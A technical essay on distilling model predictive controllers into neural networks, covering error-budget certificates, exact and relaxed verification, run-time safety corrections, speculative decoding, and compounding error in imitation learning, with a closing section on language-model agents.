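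The certificate for the reactor is therefore a proof that depends on estimates, although those estimates look fairly safe. The simulated runs add little support. If we treat the 100 starting points as a random sample, 100 runs without a failure rule out, at 99% confidence, only failure rates above about 4.6%.

### What doubling the dimension would do

The number of training points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the reactor, 6.4 million points amount to about 50 per variable, since 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 is 6.25 million. If the spacing and the range per variable stayed the same, each additional variable would multiply the total by 50:

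| State variables | Training points | Time to run the teacher on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 53 seconds |
| 4 | 6.4 million | 37 hours |
| 6 | 16 billion | 11 years |
| 8 | 41 trillion | 27,000 years |

Doubling the dimension squares the number of points. The table's counts are a little low, because the corners of a grid cell get further from its centre as the dimension rises. With a simple grid, eight variables would require 16 times as many points as the table gives. For a student with 11 inputs, like the one that controlled the robot arm, even the table's rule gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ points.

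Better training can help somewhat. Alsmeier and colleagues (2025) trained a student to match both the teacher's actions and how those actions change as the state changes. On a simulated pendulum, with 350 training points, this lowered both the largest training error and the network's Lipschitz constant, so the points could be further apart. But even if this method doubled δ, the eight-variable system would still require 160 billion points.

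### Interpolating instead of training a network

Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, do without a neural network. Their student uses *kernel interpolation*, which finds the least complex function that passes exactly through all the samples. A *norm*, written ‖·‖, measures complexity here, and it is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The drift then satisfies

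|teacher(x) − student(x)| ≤ P(x) √(‖teacher‖² − ‖student‖²),

where P(x) is zero at the samples and grows with the distance from them. An algorithm divides the state space into cubes, samples the teacher in each, and subdivides any cube that would need too many samples to meet the error budget. It therefore puts more samples where the teacher's behaviour is complicated, whereas a uniform grid has to be equally fine everywhere. To make a decision, the student only uses the samples at the corners of the small cube that contains the current state.

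For the two-variable reactor of Hertneck and colleagues, the whole procedure took 9 hours instead of about 500, and the student computes each decision in less than 50 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds. The procedure took 66 hours for a more realistic example, a device that produces a jet of cold plasma. The resulting controller is 33 megabytes and takes 100 microseconds per decision.

But this bound also depends on the teacher's norm, which nobody can calculate from a finite number of samples because the teacher could always do something complicated between them. Tokmak and colleagues calculate the norm of the interpolating function for a coarse grid and a finer one, fit an exponential curve to the two values, and use the value at which the curve levels off. They call this a heuristic and say it may sometimes fail. In the worst case, the number of samples still grows exponentially with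 the dimension.

### Calculating the largest error exactly

For linear systems with a quadratic objective, no sampling is needed. The teacher's feedback law then consists of flat pieces, as in explicit MPC. So does the function computed by a network of *ReLU* neurons, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The difference between the two therefore also consists of flat pieces, and a computer can find its largest value exactly.

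*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) describes the network with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, which records whether the neuron is on, and the teacher with one per limit in its planning problem, which records whether the best plan runs up against that limit. Once these variables are fixed, everything else is linear. The solver looks for the state and the combination of values with the largest drift. 100 neurons alone have about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once.

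They tested the method on a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and a control setting that ranges from 0 to 1. They first designed a teacher that tolerates errors of up to 0.1, then trained a student with two layers of 50 neurons on only 5,000 samples. The student's largest possible error was 0.073. This bound is proved for every state in which the teacher has a plan, without estimating a Lipschitz constant or requiring the samples to cover the states at any particular density. If a student fails, the solver also returns the state where the error is largest, and engineers can add that state to the training data.

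The method scales much better with additional state variables. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) applies it to masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three control inputs. Each calculation of the largest error, including those for eight variables, took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop. A coverage certificate as dense as the reactor's would have needed trillions of samples for the eight-variable systems.

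The number of neurons is the main constraint. In Schwan and colleagues' experiments, solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer, and also rose with the teacher's horizon. Fabiani and Goulart's student networks had between 41 and 73 neurons. In one of their systems, adding a second control input increased the time from 13 seconds to 225 with almost the same number of neurons. The robot arm's network is far larger, and the method would not apply to the arm anyway because its dynamics are nonlinear.

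The permitted error may be uncertain even when the actual error is calculated exactly. In all six of Fabiani and Goulart's systems, the largest error was well below the permitted one. However, they had numerically estimated some of the quantities used to calculate the permitted error, including how fast the teacher's total cost changes from one state to another.

### Looser bounds and direct checks

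A bound that is easier to compute may be good enough. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (Drummond, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the exact description of each neuron with quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, and does the same for the teacher's optimal plan. Finding the best bound that follows from these inequalities is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem in which every local optimum is also a global one. The bound is valid, but it may be higher than necessary because the inequalities also allow some combinations of values that the real network could never produce.

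Their example had two state variables and a planning horizon of ten steps. They trained ten networks of each size, with between 3 and 100 neurons in a single hidden layer, and compared each network's bound with the largest error they found by sampling. The bound was fairly tight for the small networks but got looser as the networks grew. Like the exact method, this one requires a linear system. In this version, the teacher can have limits on its actions but not on the states.

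One can also check the desired property directly, without an error budget. MPC stability proofs usually show that the total cost of the teacher's best plan falls at every step, which eventually brings the system to its target. Schwan and colleagues check whether this cost also falls when the student is in control. In a second version of the power converter, the teacher was not designed to tolerate errors, and the student's largest error was 0.24 on the range from 0 to 1. They still proved that the system settles at its target.

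They also compared the two approaches on a simple system in which a controller pushes a mass along a line. Fabiani and Goulart's conditions guarantee that the mass settles exactly at its target if the drift is below 0.0010 near the target and the drift's Lipschitz constant is below 0.0436. None of the trained networks met these conditions, but most of them, including some very small ones, passed the direct check. The direct check is a harder type of optimisation problem in theory, but for the larger networks it ran faster than calculating the largest error.

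## What if the student cannot be kept within the budget?

Some students, like the robot arm's, are not accurate enough for a guarantee. Engineers can still use such a student if something corrects its mistakes before they reach the system. The correction has to run at every decision, so it uses some of the time distillation saved.

### Moving to the nearest safe action

The simplest correction is *projection*, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the student would fill the water tank to 10.05 metres, the controller pumps in 5 centimetres less water, so the level stops at 10 metres.

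In most systems, it is not enough to check that the next state respects the limits. A car one metre from a wall at 100 kilometres per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no amount of braking will prevent the crash. A safe action has to lead to a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. Control theorists call a set C of states *robust control invariant* if every state in it respects the limits and has an allowed action that keeps the next state in C under any disturbance up to a stated size. The safe actions in state x are then

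safe(x) = {allowed actions u for which f(x, u) + w is in C, for every permitted disturbance w}.

The controller applies the action in safe(x) closest to the student's. If the system starts in C, it stays there, however inaccurate the student is. But the guarantee covers only the constraints, and the corrected action can still be far from the teacher's.

Paulson and Mesbah developed this method for students that copy robust MPC. Bonzanini, Paulson and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Safe Dose Delivery in Plasma Medicine*, tried it on a jet of cold plasma for medical treatment. The jet must deliver a set dose of heat quickly without warming the treated surface above 41 °C. The dose builds up twice as fast with each extra degree, so the fastest treatments run close to the limit. For their linear model with two state variables, finding the closest safe action is a small quadratic program. They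 solved it for all states in advance, as in explicit MPC, so the controller only has to look up a formula.

In a simulation with the worst permitted disturbance, the network on its own let the temperature exceed the 41 °C limit. Projection kept the temperature within the limit, but the treatment took about 35% longer. Experiments on the real device showed the same pattern.

Much of the problem came from the teacher, which planned as if there were no disturbances. The student copied it well, including this flaw. No error budget would have helped, because even a perfect copy would have had the same flaw. Projection, however, corrects unsafe actions regardless of their source.

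The difficulty is finding the set C. Standard software can compute it for small linear systems, but the computation becomes demanding in higher dimensions and is hard in general for nonlinear systems. A *predictive safety filter* avoids computing C by searching at every step for a safe plan close to the student's proposal. However, that search is an optimisation problem with no guaranteed time limit. Engineers could train a second network to imitate the filter, but that network would need its own error budget.

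### Keeping the last safe plan in reserve

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, do without any optimisation at run time. Their student outputs a whole plan of N actions, and at each step the controller does the following:

1. It simulates the student's plan on the model and checks that the plan respects every limit and ends in the terminal set.
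2. If the plan passes, the controller compares its cost with that of a stored backup plan and picks the cheaper one. If the plan fails, it picks the backup.
3. It applies the first action of the chosen plan.
4. It stores the rest of that plan, plus one action from the backup control law, as the next backup.

The controller carries out the leftover plan when necessary, whereas the proof of recursive feasibility for the robust teacher only required such a plan to exist. The leftover plan stays safe as long as the system moves as the model predicts, so if there is a safe plan at the start, there is one at every later step.

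The comparison of costs makes the system settle. Once the first step is over, the leftover plan costs less than the original by at least the cost of that step, and the controller never switches to a more expensive plan:

cost of next plan ≤ cost of present plan − l(x, u).

Since costs cannot be negative, the step costs l(x, u) must add up to a finite total, and the state has to approach the target.

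Safety does not depend on how far the student drifts from the teacher. A network that produced random numbers would be just as safe, because the controller would carry out its initial plan and then follow the backup law. The error budget determines how useful the student is. If the teacher is robust and the student's whole plan stays within budget, the plan always passes the safety check.

Hose and colleagues simulated the reactor of Hertneck and colleagues, using a plan of ten longer steps instead of 180, and a quadcopter with ten state variables flying near a wall. With the student alone, 99.9% of the reactor runs and 84.8% of the quadcopter runs were safe. With the check, every run was safe. The quadcopter fell back on its backup plan in 8% of steps, mostly because the student's plan would have broken a limit. The reactor did so in 49% of steps, but almost always because the backup scored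 better on the control objective, so a high fallback rate doesn't necessarily mean the student is dangerous.

The quadcopter's student learned from 9.6 million samples, about as many as a grid with five values for each state variable. A proof that relies on covering the state space with samples would have needed roughly 10¹⁷ of them at the density Alsmeier and colleagues used for their reactor.

The method needs a safe initial plan, which is easy to find if the system starts at rest but may otherwise require running the teacher once. More seriously, the backup plan is safe only if the system moves as the model predicts. If a gust of wind pushes the quadcopter off course, the stored plan may no longer clear the wall. Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work. One could presumably add margins for them, as in robust MPC, though this usually makes the controller more cautious.

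### Repairing a plan instead of discarding it

A student's plan that slightly exceeds a limit may be close to a very good one, so Wang and colleagues try to repair it. They simulate the plan, approximate the system around the resulting path with a linear one, and find the smallest change to the path and actions that satisfies all the limits in the approximation. This problem is convex, so a solver can find the best solution efficiently. Because the real system isn't linear, the new plan may still slightly break a limit, so they repeat the procedure from there.

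The repairs provably converge to an admissible plan if the student's plan is close enough to an admissible plan at which the active limits satisfy a technical independence condition. Each round then roughly squares the remaining error, for example reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001. The theorem doesn't specify how close the student's plan must be, so an engineer can't use it to predict which plans the method will repair.

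In their example, a pump fills one water tank, which drains into a second. Both levels must stay between 0.1 and 30 centimetres. On 6,372 states, only 38.56% of the student's plans kept both levels within these limits. After at most ten rounds of repair, 99.92% did, which leaves about five failures. The student had trained on these 6,372 states, so the success rate on new states could be lower.

An admissible plan can still be a bad one, and if it costs much more than the teacher's, the system may never settle. Let J(x) be the cost of the repaired plan, V(x) the cost of the teacher's best plan and x_ref the target. Wang and colleagues require that

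J(x) − V(x) ≤ η‖x − x_ref‖² + β.

Here η is a tolerance for extra cost, not the error budget. It allows more extra cost far from the target than near it, while β allows a fixed amount everywhere.

To see why this is enough, suppose that each step costs at least q‖x − x_ref‖², with q larger than η. After one step, the rest of the repaired plan costs J(x) minus the cost of that step. The teacher's best plan from the new state x⁺ can't cost more than this, so

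V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − (q − η)‖x − x_ref‖² + β.

Far from the target, the middle term outweighs β and the cost falls. If V(x) also lies between a‖x − x_ref‖² and b‖x − x_ref‖², this becomes

V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) + β, with ρ = 1 − (q − η)/b.

Over many steps, the effect of the starting state dies out, and the system ends up within a distance of

√(β / (a(1 − ρ)))

from the target. With a = 1, b = 10, q = 1, η = 0.7 and β = 0.003, for example, ρ is 0.97 and the distance is about 0.32. If β is zero, the system converges to the target itself. Choosing a larger η makes it possible to get by with a smaller β, but it also raises ρ, so the guaranteed convergence is slower.

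The theorem requires this bound throughout a region of states, and there is no formula for V(x). Wang and colleagues bound V(x) from below by letting the model follow some paths that the real system could not, which cannot raise the cost of the best plan. They bound J(x) from above by fitting a linear function that lies above the costs at 165 random states in each part of the region. With 99% confidence, this upper bound holds for at least 95% of the states in that part. Wherever the combined bound is too loose, they divide the region further. After 200 rounds, the required β was zero over much of the region, and the positive values were concentrated near the target.

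However, the system could spend a lot of time in the remaining 5% of states. The repaired plan's cost might be high enough there to make V rise from one step to the next, and the system could leave the region. Wang and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the probabilistic bound is not enough by itself. The theorem also assumes an admissible plan in every state, but the repairs failed in a few. Their results make it plausible that the tanks settle near their target levels, but don't prove it.

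### Giving the solver a head start

A more cautious option is to keep the original solver and use the network's plan as its starting point (a *warm start*). The solver still enforces every limit, so the guarantees of exact MPC remain.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets*, did this for linear systems. Their solver adjusts the network's plan until it is admissible, then improves it iteratively. It stops once the plan's extra cost is provably no larger than the cost assigned to the system's current distance from the target. The controller then makes enough progress at each step to outweigh the extra cost, much as in the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

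Their largest system had 36 state variables and a horizon of 50 steps. Starting from scratch and solving to the optimum took 1,612 iterations on average, compared with 28 for their method. The warm start alone reduced the average to 400, and stopping early alone reduced it to 1,262. The worst case improved less, from 2,559 iterations to 391. The method took about half the computing time of the best alternative they tested.

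A controller has a deadline, so its worst-case solving time matters. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2026 text on robot control, points out that a low average isn't enough, because an occasional overrun can leave the controller acting on an outdated state.

It's also unclear how much a network adds, because a solver can usually start from its own previous plan. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues conclude that the method of Chen and colleagues only benefits controllers that can already run in real time. But Schmidtobreick, Arnström and colleagues (2025), in *Warm-starting active-set solvers using graph neural networks*, note that reusing the previous solution can make the worst case slower. Their network predicts which limits the best plan will reach, and this took fewer iterations than starting from scratch. For nonlinear systems, however, Hose and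 colleagues cite a study in which warm starts from a network increased the average computing time.

### Drafting with a small language model

*Speculative decoding* applies this division of labour to language models. A language model generates one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. A small student model drafts several tokens, then the large teacher model computes its own probabilities for all the drafted positions in one pass, which takes about as long as generating a single token.

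The procedure goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token a with probability

min(1, teacher(a) / student(a)).

At the first rejection, speculative decoding throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token a with probability proportional to max(0, teacher(a) − student(a)).

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and the student gives it 0.9. If the student drafts "no", the procedure always accepts it, because the teacher considers "no" more likely than the student does. If the student drafts "yes", the procedure accepts it with probability 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and otherwise replaces it with "no". The final probabilities are

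yes: 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6

no: 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4,

exactly the same as the teacher's.

This works for any number of possible tokens. The chance that the student drafts token a and the procedure accepts it is the smaller of student(a) and teacher(a). If this is less than teacher(a), the replacement step makes up the difference. The same argument applies at each later position, so the whole text has the same distribution as text sampled from the teacher alone.

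In the example, the chance of a rejection is 0.3, the total variation distance between the two models. The student's drift therefore affects only the speed in speculative decoding. Suppose the student drafts two tokens at a time and the rejection rate is 0.3 at both positions. Each teacher pass yields 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² = 2.19 tokens on average, because the teacher always supplies one token itself, either replacing a rejected token or adding one after a fully accepted draft. If a student pass takes 5% as long as a teacher pass, the text appears about twice as fast as with the teacher alone. If the student's drafts were always rejected, the text would appear about 9% more slowly.

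With speculative decoding, the combined system has zero drift, but the teacher still has to run, even on drafted tokens that are then thrown away. This saves time without necessarily saving computation, and it adds no protection against the teacher's mistakes. Calling the teacher only when the student's confidence is low could save more teacher runs, but the student could drift whenever the teacher isn't called.

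### Paying in advance or at every step

For controllers, online corrections are slow compared with the student alone but fast compared with the original solver:

| System and correction | Student alone | Student with correction | Remaining speed-up over the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma jet, projection | 0.5 ms | 2 ms | 25 to 90 times |
| Reactor, backup plan | 0.001 ms | 0.083 ms | about 10,000 times |
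| Quadcopter, backup plan | 0.065 ms | 0.211 ms | about 10,000 times |
| Water tanks, repair | 0.043 ms | 1.33 ms | 105 times |

The two largest speed-ups are somewhat inflated, because Hose and colleagues compared their method with a solver that had no warm start. The water tanks didn't need a speed-up, since their solver took 0.14 seconds and the pump needs a new setting only every 1.4 seconds.

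An offline bound avoids this extra time. Alsmeier and colleagues say an advantage of their certificate is that engineers have the guarantee before deployment and need no safety filter afterwards. In return, the engineers have to accept a more cautious teacher, compute millions of training samples, and trust estimates such as the teacher's Lipschitz constant. If one of those estimates is wrong, the student may exceed its budget in operation without anyone noticing.

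A run-time check only has to handle the state the system is in, so the student can be unreliable in other states without doing harm. But the check must finish before every deadline, and it needs an accurate model and a safe fallback. Even the 146 microseconds needed to simulate the quadcopter's plan would be too long for a controller that must act every 50 microseconds.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches. Hose and colleagues trained their students on robust teachers so that more of the plans would pass the check. The margin then means fewer fallbacks, and a student that exceeds its budget reduces performance somewhat but doesn't make the system unsafe.

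Online checks are practical here because checking a plan is much faster than finding one. Simulating the quadcopter's ten planned steps takes a fraction of a millisecond, whereas the solver takes more than a second to choose them. In tasks where checking a plan takes as long as finding one, a check at every step would cancel out the time saved by distillation.

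## When do small errors grow over time?

Even if a student rarely errs on recordings of the teacher's runs, its errors can compound once it takes control. If nothing corrects the student while it runs, its safety depends on how fast those errors can grow.

### How one mistake can spoil a whole run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much small errors can add to the total cost of a run. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the student would choose a different action from the teacher, averaged over the steps of the teacher's own runs. The student's expected total cost is then at most T²ε higher than the teacher's.

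To see where the T² comes from, start the student and the teacher in the same state, with the same luck in anything random. As long as the student chooses the teacher's actions, it visits the teacher's states, where its average error rate is ε. The chance that it makes any mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake, the student may be in states that its training data never covered. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have with the teacher, and there are at most T of them:

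extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With T = 1,000 steps and a per-step mistake probability of ε = 10⁻⁵, at most 1% of runs contain a mistake, but each of those runs can lose up to 1,000 steps. The average loss can therefore be as high as 10 steps per run, compared with 0.01 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. Making the run ten times longer raises the bound from 10 to 1,000 steps.

Some tasks come close to this bound. Suppose a student has to keep repeating its previous answer, yes or no. One slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses the error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula for the expected number of wrong answers in a task like this, which gives about 5 for the same T and ε.

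### Training on the student's own states

The bound is so high because the student gets no training in the states that follow its mistakes. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation):

1. Record the teacher's runs and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act, and ask the teacher what it would have done in each state the student visits.
3. Add these answers to the data and train a new student on everything collected so far.
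4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the student that does best in validation.

This is an early form of on-policy distillation, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding error.

Suppose the student now has an error rate of ε on the states it visits itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Then the extra cost is at most uTε. To prove this, let the student control the first t steps and the teacher the rest. Giving the student one more step changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, which happens with probability ε on average. A disagreement adds at most u, so each extra step adds at most uε on average, and handing over the whole run takes T such steps.

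The improvement depends on u. If a kart in a racing game drifts towards the edge of the track and the teacher can steer it back within five steps, u is about 5 and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.05. If the kart has gone over a cliff and the teacher can't bring it back, u can be as high as 1,000 and the bound is 10 again.

The two bounds also use different error rates. A student may be wrong more often on its own states than on the teacher's, especially if it is too small to learn the right action in all of them. The guarantee for DAgger itself uses the error rate of the best single student on all the states collected, adds a constant, and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Each round adds work for a slow teacher. The student must also act before it is reliable, which is harmless in a simulation but may not be in a real reactor.

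For controllers, training on the states the student reaches can bring a large gain. In *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*, Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2023) trained students to copy MPC on simulated linear systems that are unstable without control. They trained one student with an older relative of DAgger, which trains a separate network for each time step on the states that the earlier networks reach. With three state variables and runs of 30 steps, this student's cost was less than 1.2 times the teacher's. A second student, trained only on the teacher's runs (900 of them), had a cost more than 40 times the teacher's. With five state variables, the ratios were below 1.13 and above 240, and the first student needed only half as many runs as the second.

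### Why longer runs need not be worse

Training only on recordings of the teacher, called *behaviour cloning*, can do better than the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied students trained with *log-loss*, the same loss developers use to train language models. If the student gives probability p to the teacher's action, its loss is ln(1/p), which is 0.01 for p = 0.99 and 4.6 for p = 0.01.

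Adding up the log-loss over a run amounts to multiplying the probabilities of all its actions. Training therefore picks the student that makes the teacher's entire runs most probable. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared *Hellinger distance* between the student's runs and the teacher's,

D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²,

where P and Q are the probabilities of a run under the two policies. Suppose training chooses among |Π| possible students, one of which equals the teacher, and uses n recorded runs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

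D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

If the teacher always chooses the same action in the same state, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most 4R·D², where R is the largest possible reward for a whole run. So

shortfall ≤ 8R ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

and T doesn't appear. With a million possible students, 10,000 runs and 99% confidence, the shortfall is at most 1.5% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

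The proof works because it counts runs with a disagreement instead of individual disagreements. Student and teacher visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. If that chance is low on the teacher's runs, it is also low on the student's.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. Their T²ε is the chance of a mistake in a run, Tε, times the harm it can do, T. Log-loss training keeps the chance of a mistake low however long the run is, and R replaces T as the harm. If a coding task earns one point when the finished program works, R is 1 however many steps the task takes. If every step can earn a point, R equals T, and the shortfall can still grow in proportion to T.

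The result needs several assumptions:

- **The student can match the teacher exactly.** If even the best available student has some per-step error, the usual guarantee contains T again. Foster and colleagues can remove it only by assuming that the best student is close to the teacher over whole runs, in a strict sense.
- **The same network acts at every step.** With a separate network for each step, there is more to learn in a longer run, and the bound grows with T.
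- **The teacher is deterministic.** If it acts at random, the shortfall can fall as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. If every step can earn a point, the number of runs needed can grow with T², even when the teacher corrects the student during training.

The first assumption is the most doubtful for distillation, because the student is usually smaller than its teacher. Foster and colleagues gave both the same architecture, which makes an exact match possible. Longer runs didn't noticeably increase the shortfall on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but they did on a language task in which the student had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the teacher, which needs a more complicated network to close longer sequences correctly.

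Under the same assumptions, no method that lets the teacher correct the student can do better in general. But Foster and colleagues construct a case in which correction helps a great deal. The teacher's first action is very hard to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. A student trained only on recordings has to learn that first action, whereas a student trained with DAgger can skip it and learn to recover. A small student might benefit in the same way.

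### Why continuous actions are different

The arguments so far depend on the student choosing exactly the same action as the teacher most of the time. A student that sets a reactor's coolant flow to 0.803 instead of 0.800 counts as disagreeing, and this will happen at practically every step, so ε is practically 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a student can learn a simple function to within about 1/n from n examples and still almost never give exactly the right value.

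For continuous actions, what matters is whether small deviations shrink or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of *incremental stability*. Suppose two copies of a system start a distance g apart, and their actions at step k differ by d_k. The system is stable in this sense if, after t steps, the distance between them is at most

Cρᵗg + Cρᵗ⁻¹d₁ + Cρᵗ⁻²d₂ + … + Cd_t, with ρ < 1.

Simchowitz and colleagues require the effect of every earlier difference to fade exponentially, both when actions do not respond to the state and when the teacher is in control.

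Even so, they prove that a student's error in operation can be exponentially larger than its error on the teacher's states. The factor is at least 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the student is. Leaving aside constant factors and that limit, an error of 10⁻⁵ would take 236 steps to grow to 1. The result covers any method that learns only from recordings, even if they include rewards, as long as it produces a smooth, deterministic student. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help.

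### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that the student can't tell apart. With one choice of numbers, the first is

x₁⁺ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁

x₂⁺ = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

and the second is

x₁⁺ = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁

x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ + u₂.

If all actions are zero, both systems return to zero by themselves. In the recordings, x₁ is always zero, and the teacher chooses u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. This keeps x₁ at zero and shrinks x₂ to a fifth of its value at each step. The recordings are therefore identical for both systems, and they never show how the teacher reacts when x₁ is not zero.

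A smooth student behaves almost linearly near zero, so it will output u₁ = −0.6x₂ + ax₁, where a is a guess. The −0.6x₂ term, copied from the teacher, cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁ that kept the first system stable. Each step now multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in the first system and by −0.9 + a in the second. For x₁ to shrink in both, both factors would have to lie between −1 and 1, which is impossible because they are always 2.3 apart. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the size of x₁ grow by 15% per step in either system. An error of 10⁻⁵ then reaches 1 in 83 steps.

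In the full construction, half the runs start in another region, where the teacher's action is a complicated function of the state. The student gets this action slightly wrong, which moves x₁ slightly away from zero and starts the growth. A student that always did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the teacher.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a nonlinear system of this kind. During training, the error on held-out recordings fell, but the error with the student in control rose. In the long run, even random actions did better than any of the trained students, because the system damps random errors by itself.

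### What can stop the growth

An engineer who knows the dynamics can avoid this problem. If the first system is the real one, any a between −2.4 and −0.4 makes x₁ shrink. In general, if the student keeps the real system stable, its error in operation is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the teacher's states, no matter how long it runs.

More varied recordings also help. If x₁ had sometimes been nonzero, the teacher's reactions would have revealed the right a. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the length of the run if the teacher keeps the system stable and the recorded states are spread smoothly in every direction.

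A more complicated student can sometimes manage without either. In the example, it could alternate between a = −1.4 and a = 0.9. One of these is right for each system, so x₁ is zero after at most two steps, although it may more than double in the first. This may partly explain why *diffusion policies*, which can draw their actions from complicated probability distributions, did better than ordinary networks in the experiment. But if the system is unstable without control and has enough state variables, the error can double at every step with any kind of student. At that rate, an error of 10⁻⁵ reaches 1 in 17 steps.

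Two common practices in robotics also help, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In *action chunking*, the student plans several actions at once and carries them all out before it observes the state again. An MPC controller replans after every action, but it works out its reactions from a model, whereas a student may have learned the wrong ones. If the system is stable without feedback, earlier errors fade during the chunk. Under some further conditions, a fairly short chunk is enough to keep the error in operation within a constant multiple of the training error.

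On a difficult simulated task for a robot arm, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. Predicting long chunks but carrying out only the first action helped much less. The arm has built-in controllers that steer it to each commanded position, which makes it stable. On a simulated running robot without such controllers, chunking severely hurt performance.

However, the student may not need to take several actions between observations to reduce compounding error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunking with a student that acts at every step but bases each action on an older state. In theory, this delay reduces compounding error by exactly as much as chunking does.

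For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random pushes to the teacher's actions while it is in control, but recording the original actions. The student then learns from examples of the teacher recovering. A student's errors enter the system through its actions, just as the pushes do, so the data are richest in the directions where errors grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of runs with and without pushes limits the growth of squared error to a multiple of T. On the running robot, this worked about as well as DAgger and needed only one round of data collection. Recording the pushed actions instead severely degraded the student's performance.

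The proof assumes that the teacher's actions change smoothly with the state. As Zhang and colleagues note, this isn't strictly true of MPC.

### Why the guarantees for MPC still hold

The error budgets of Hertneck and colleagues are compatible with all this because they limit the drift in every state the student visits. If every action is within η of the teacher's, and the system is incrementally stable with the teacher in control, the stability formula keeps the student's path within

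C(η + ρη + ρ²η + …) = Cη / (1 − ρ)

of the teacher's. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, that is 20η, even after ten million steps. Constraint tightening reserves room for deviations like this.

The student in the two-system example violates the condition. Its drift is zero when x₁ is zero, but in the first system it uses a = −0.25 instead of the correct −1.4, so its drift is 1.15 times x₁ and grows as x₁ moves away from zero. Testing the student on its own runs would reveal this, as would a proof of the error bound for every state, but no average over the teacher's states would.

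Engineers can run such tests because they have a model of the dynamics and can compute the MPC controller's action in any state. Ahn and colleagues object that Hertneck and colleagues, like Karg and Lucia, train the student without letting it act, so its errors compound. This seems less of a problem for the reactor, where the training states formed a grid over the whole region and the student had to pass a test on its own runs. Ahn and colleagues also combine the two approaches. They prove that if a student copies a robust MPC controller of a known linear system and trains on enough of its own runs, it probably stays within its error budget and breaks no constraints.

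### Which case is a language model agent?

An agent that writes text and runs commands mostly resembles the case that Ross and Bagnell studied. Its actions are tokens, which either match the teacher's or don't, so the proof about small deviations that keep growing doesn't apply directly. When the agent only writes text, the dynamics are known exactly, because the next state is the old text plus one token. When it runs commands, the next state depends on files, servers and other people, and nobody has a complete model of those.

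Training with log-loss and using one network for every step match the assumptions of Foster and colleagues' theorem. But language models usually sample their tokens at random, and a small student generally can't match a large teacher exactly, so longer tasks may still be riskier.

The harm from one wrong action also varies widely. If an agent introduces a bug and a test fails, a competent teacher could fix it in a few steps, so u is small and training on the agent's own states should help. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, the teacher can't undo it. DAgger can make that mistake less frequent, but it can't reduce the harm when it happens. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes several recent methods that train agents from situations they or earlier agents reached.

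Real agents don't fit any of these formulas neatly. If mistakes were independent and each one ruined the task, an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per step would let 99% of 1,000-step tasks succeed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats this as a useful baseline but finds that real results deviate from it in both directions. Runs tend to go either well or completely wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

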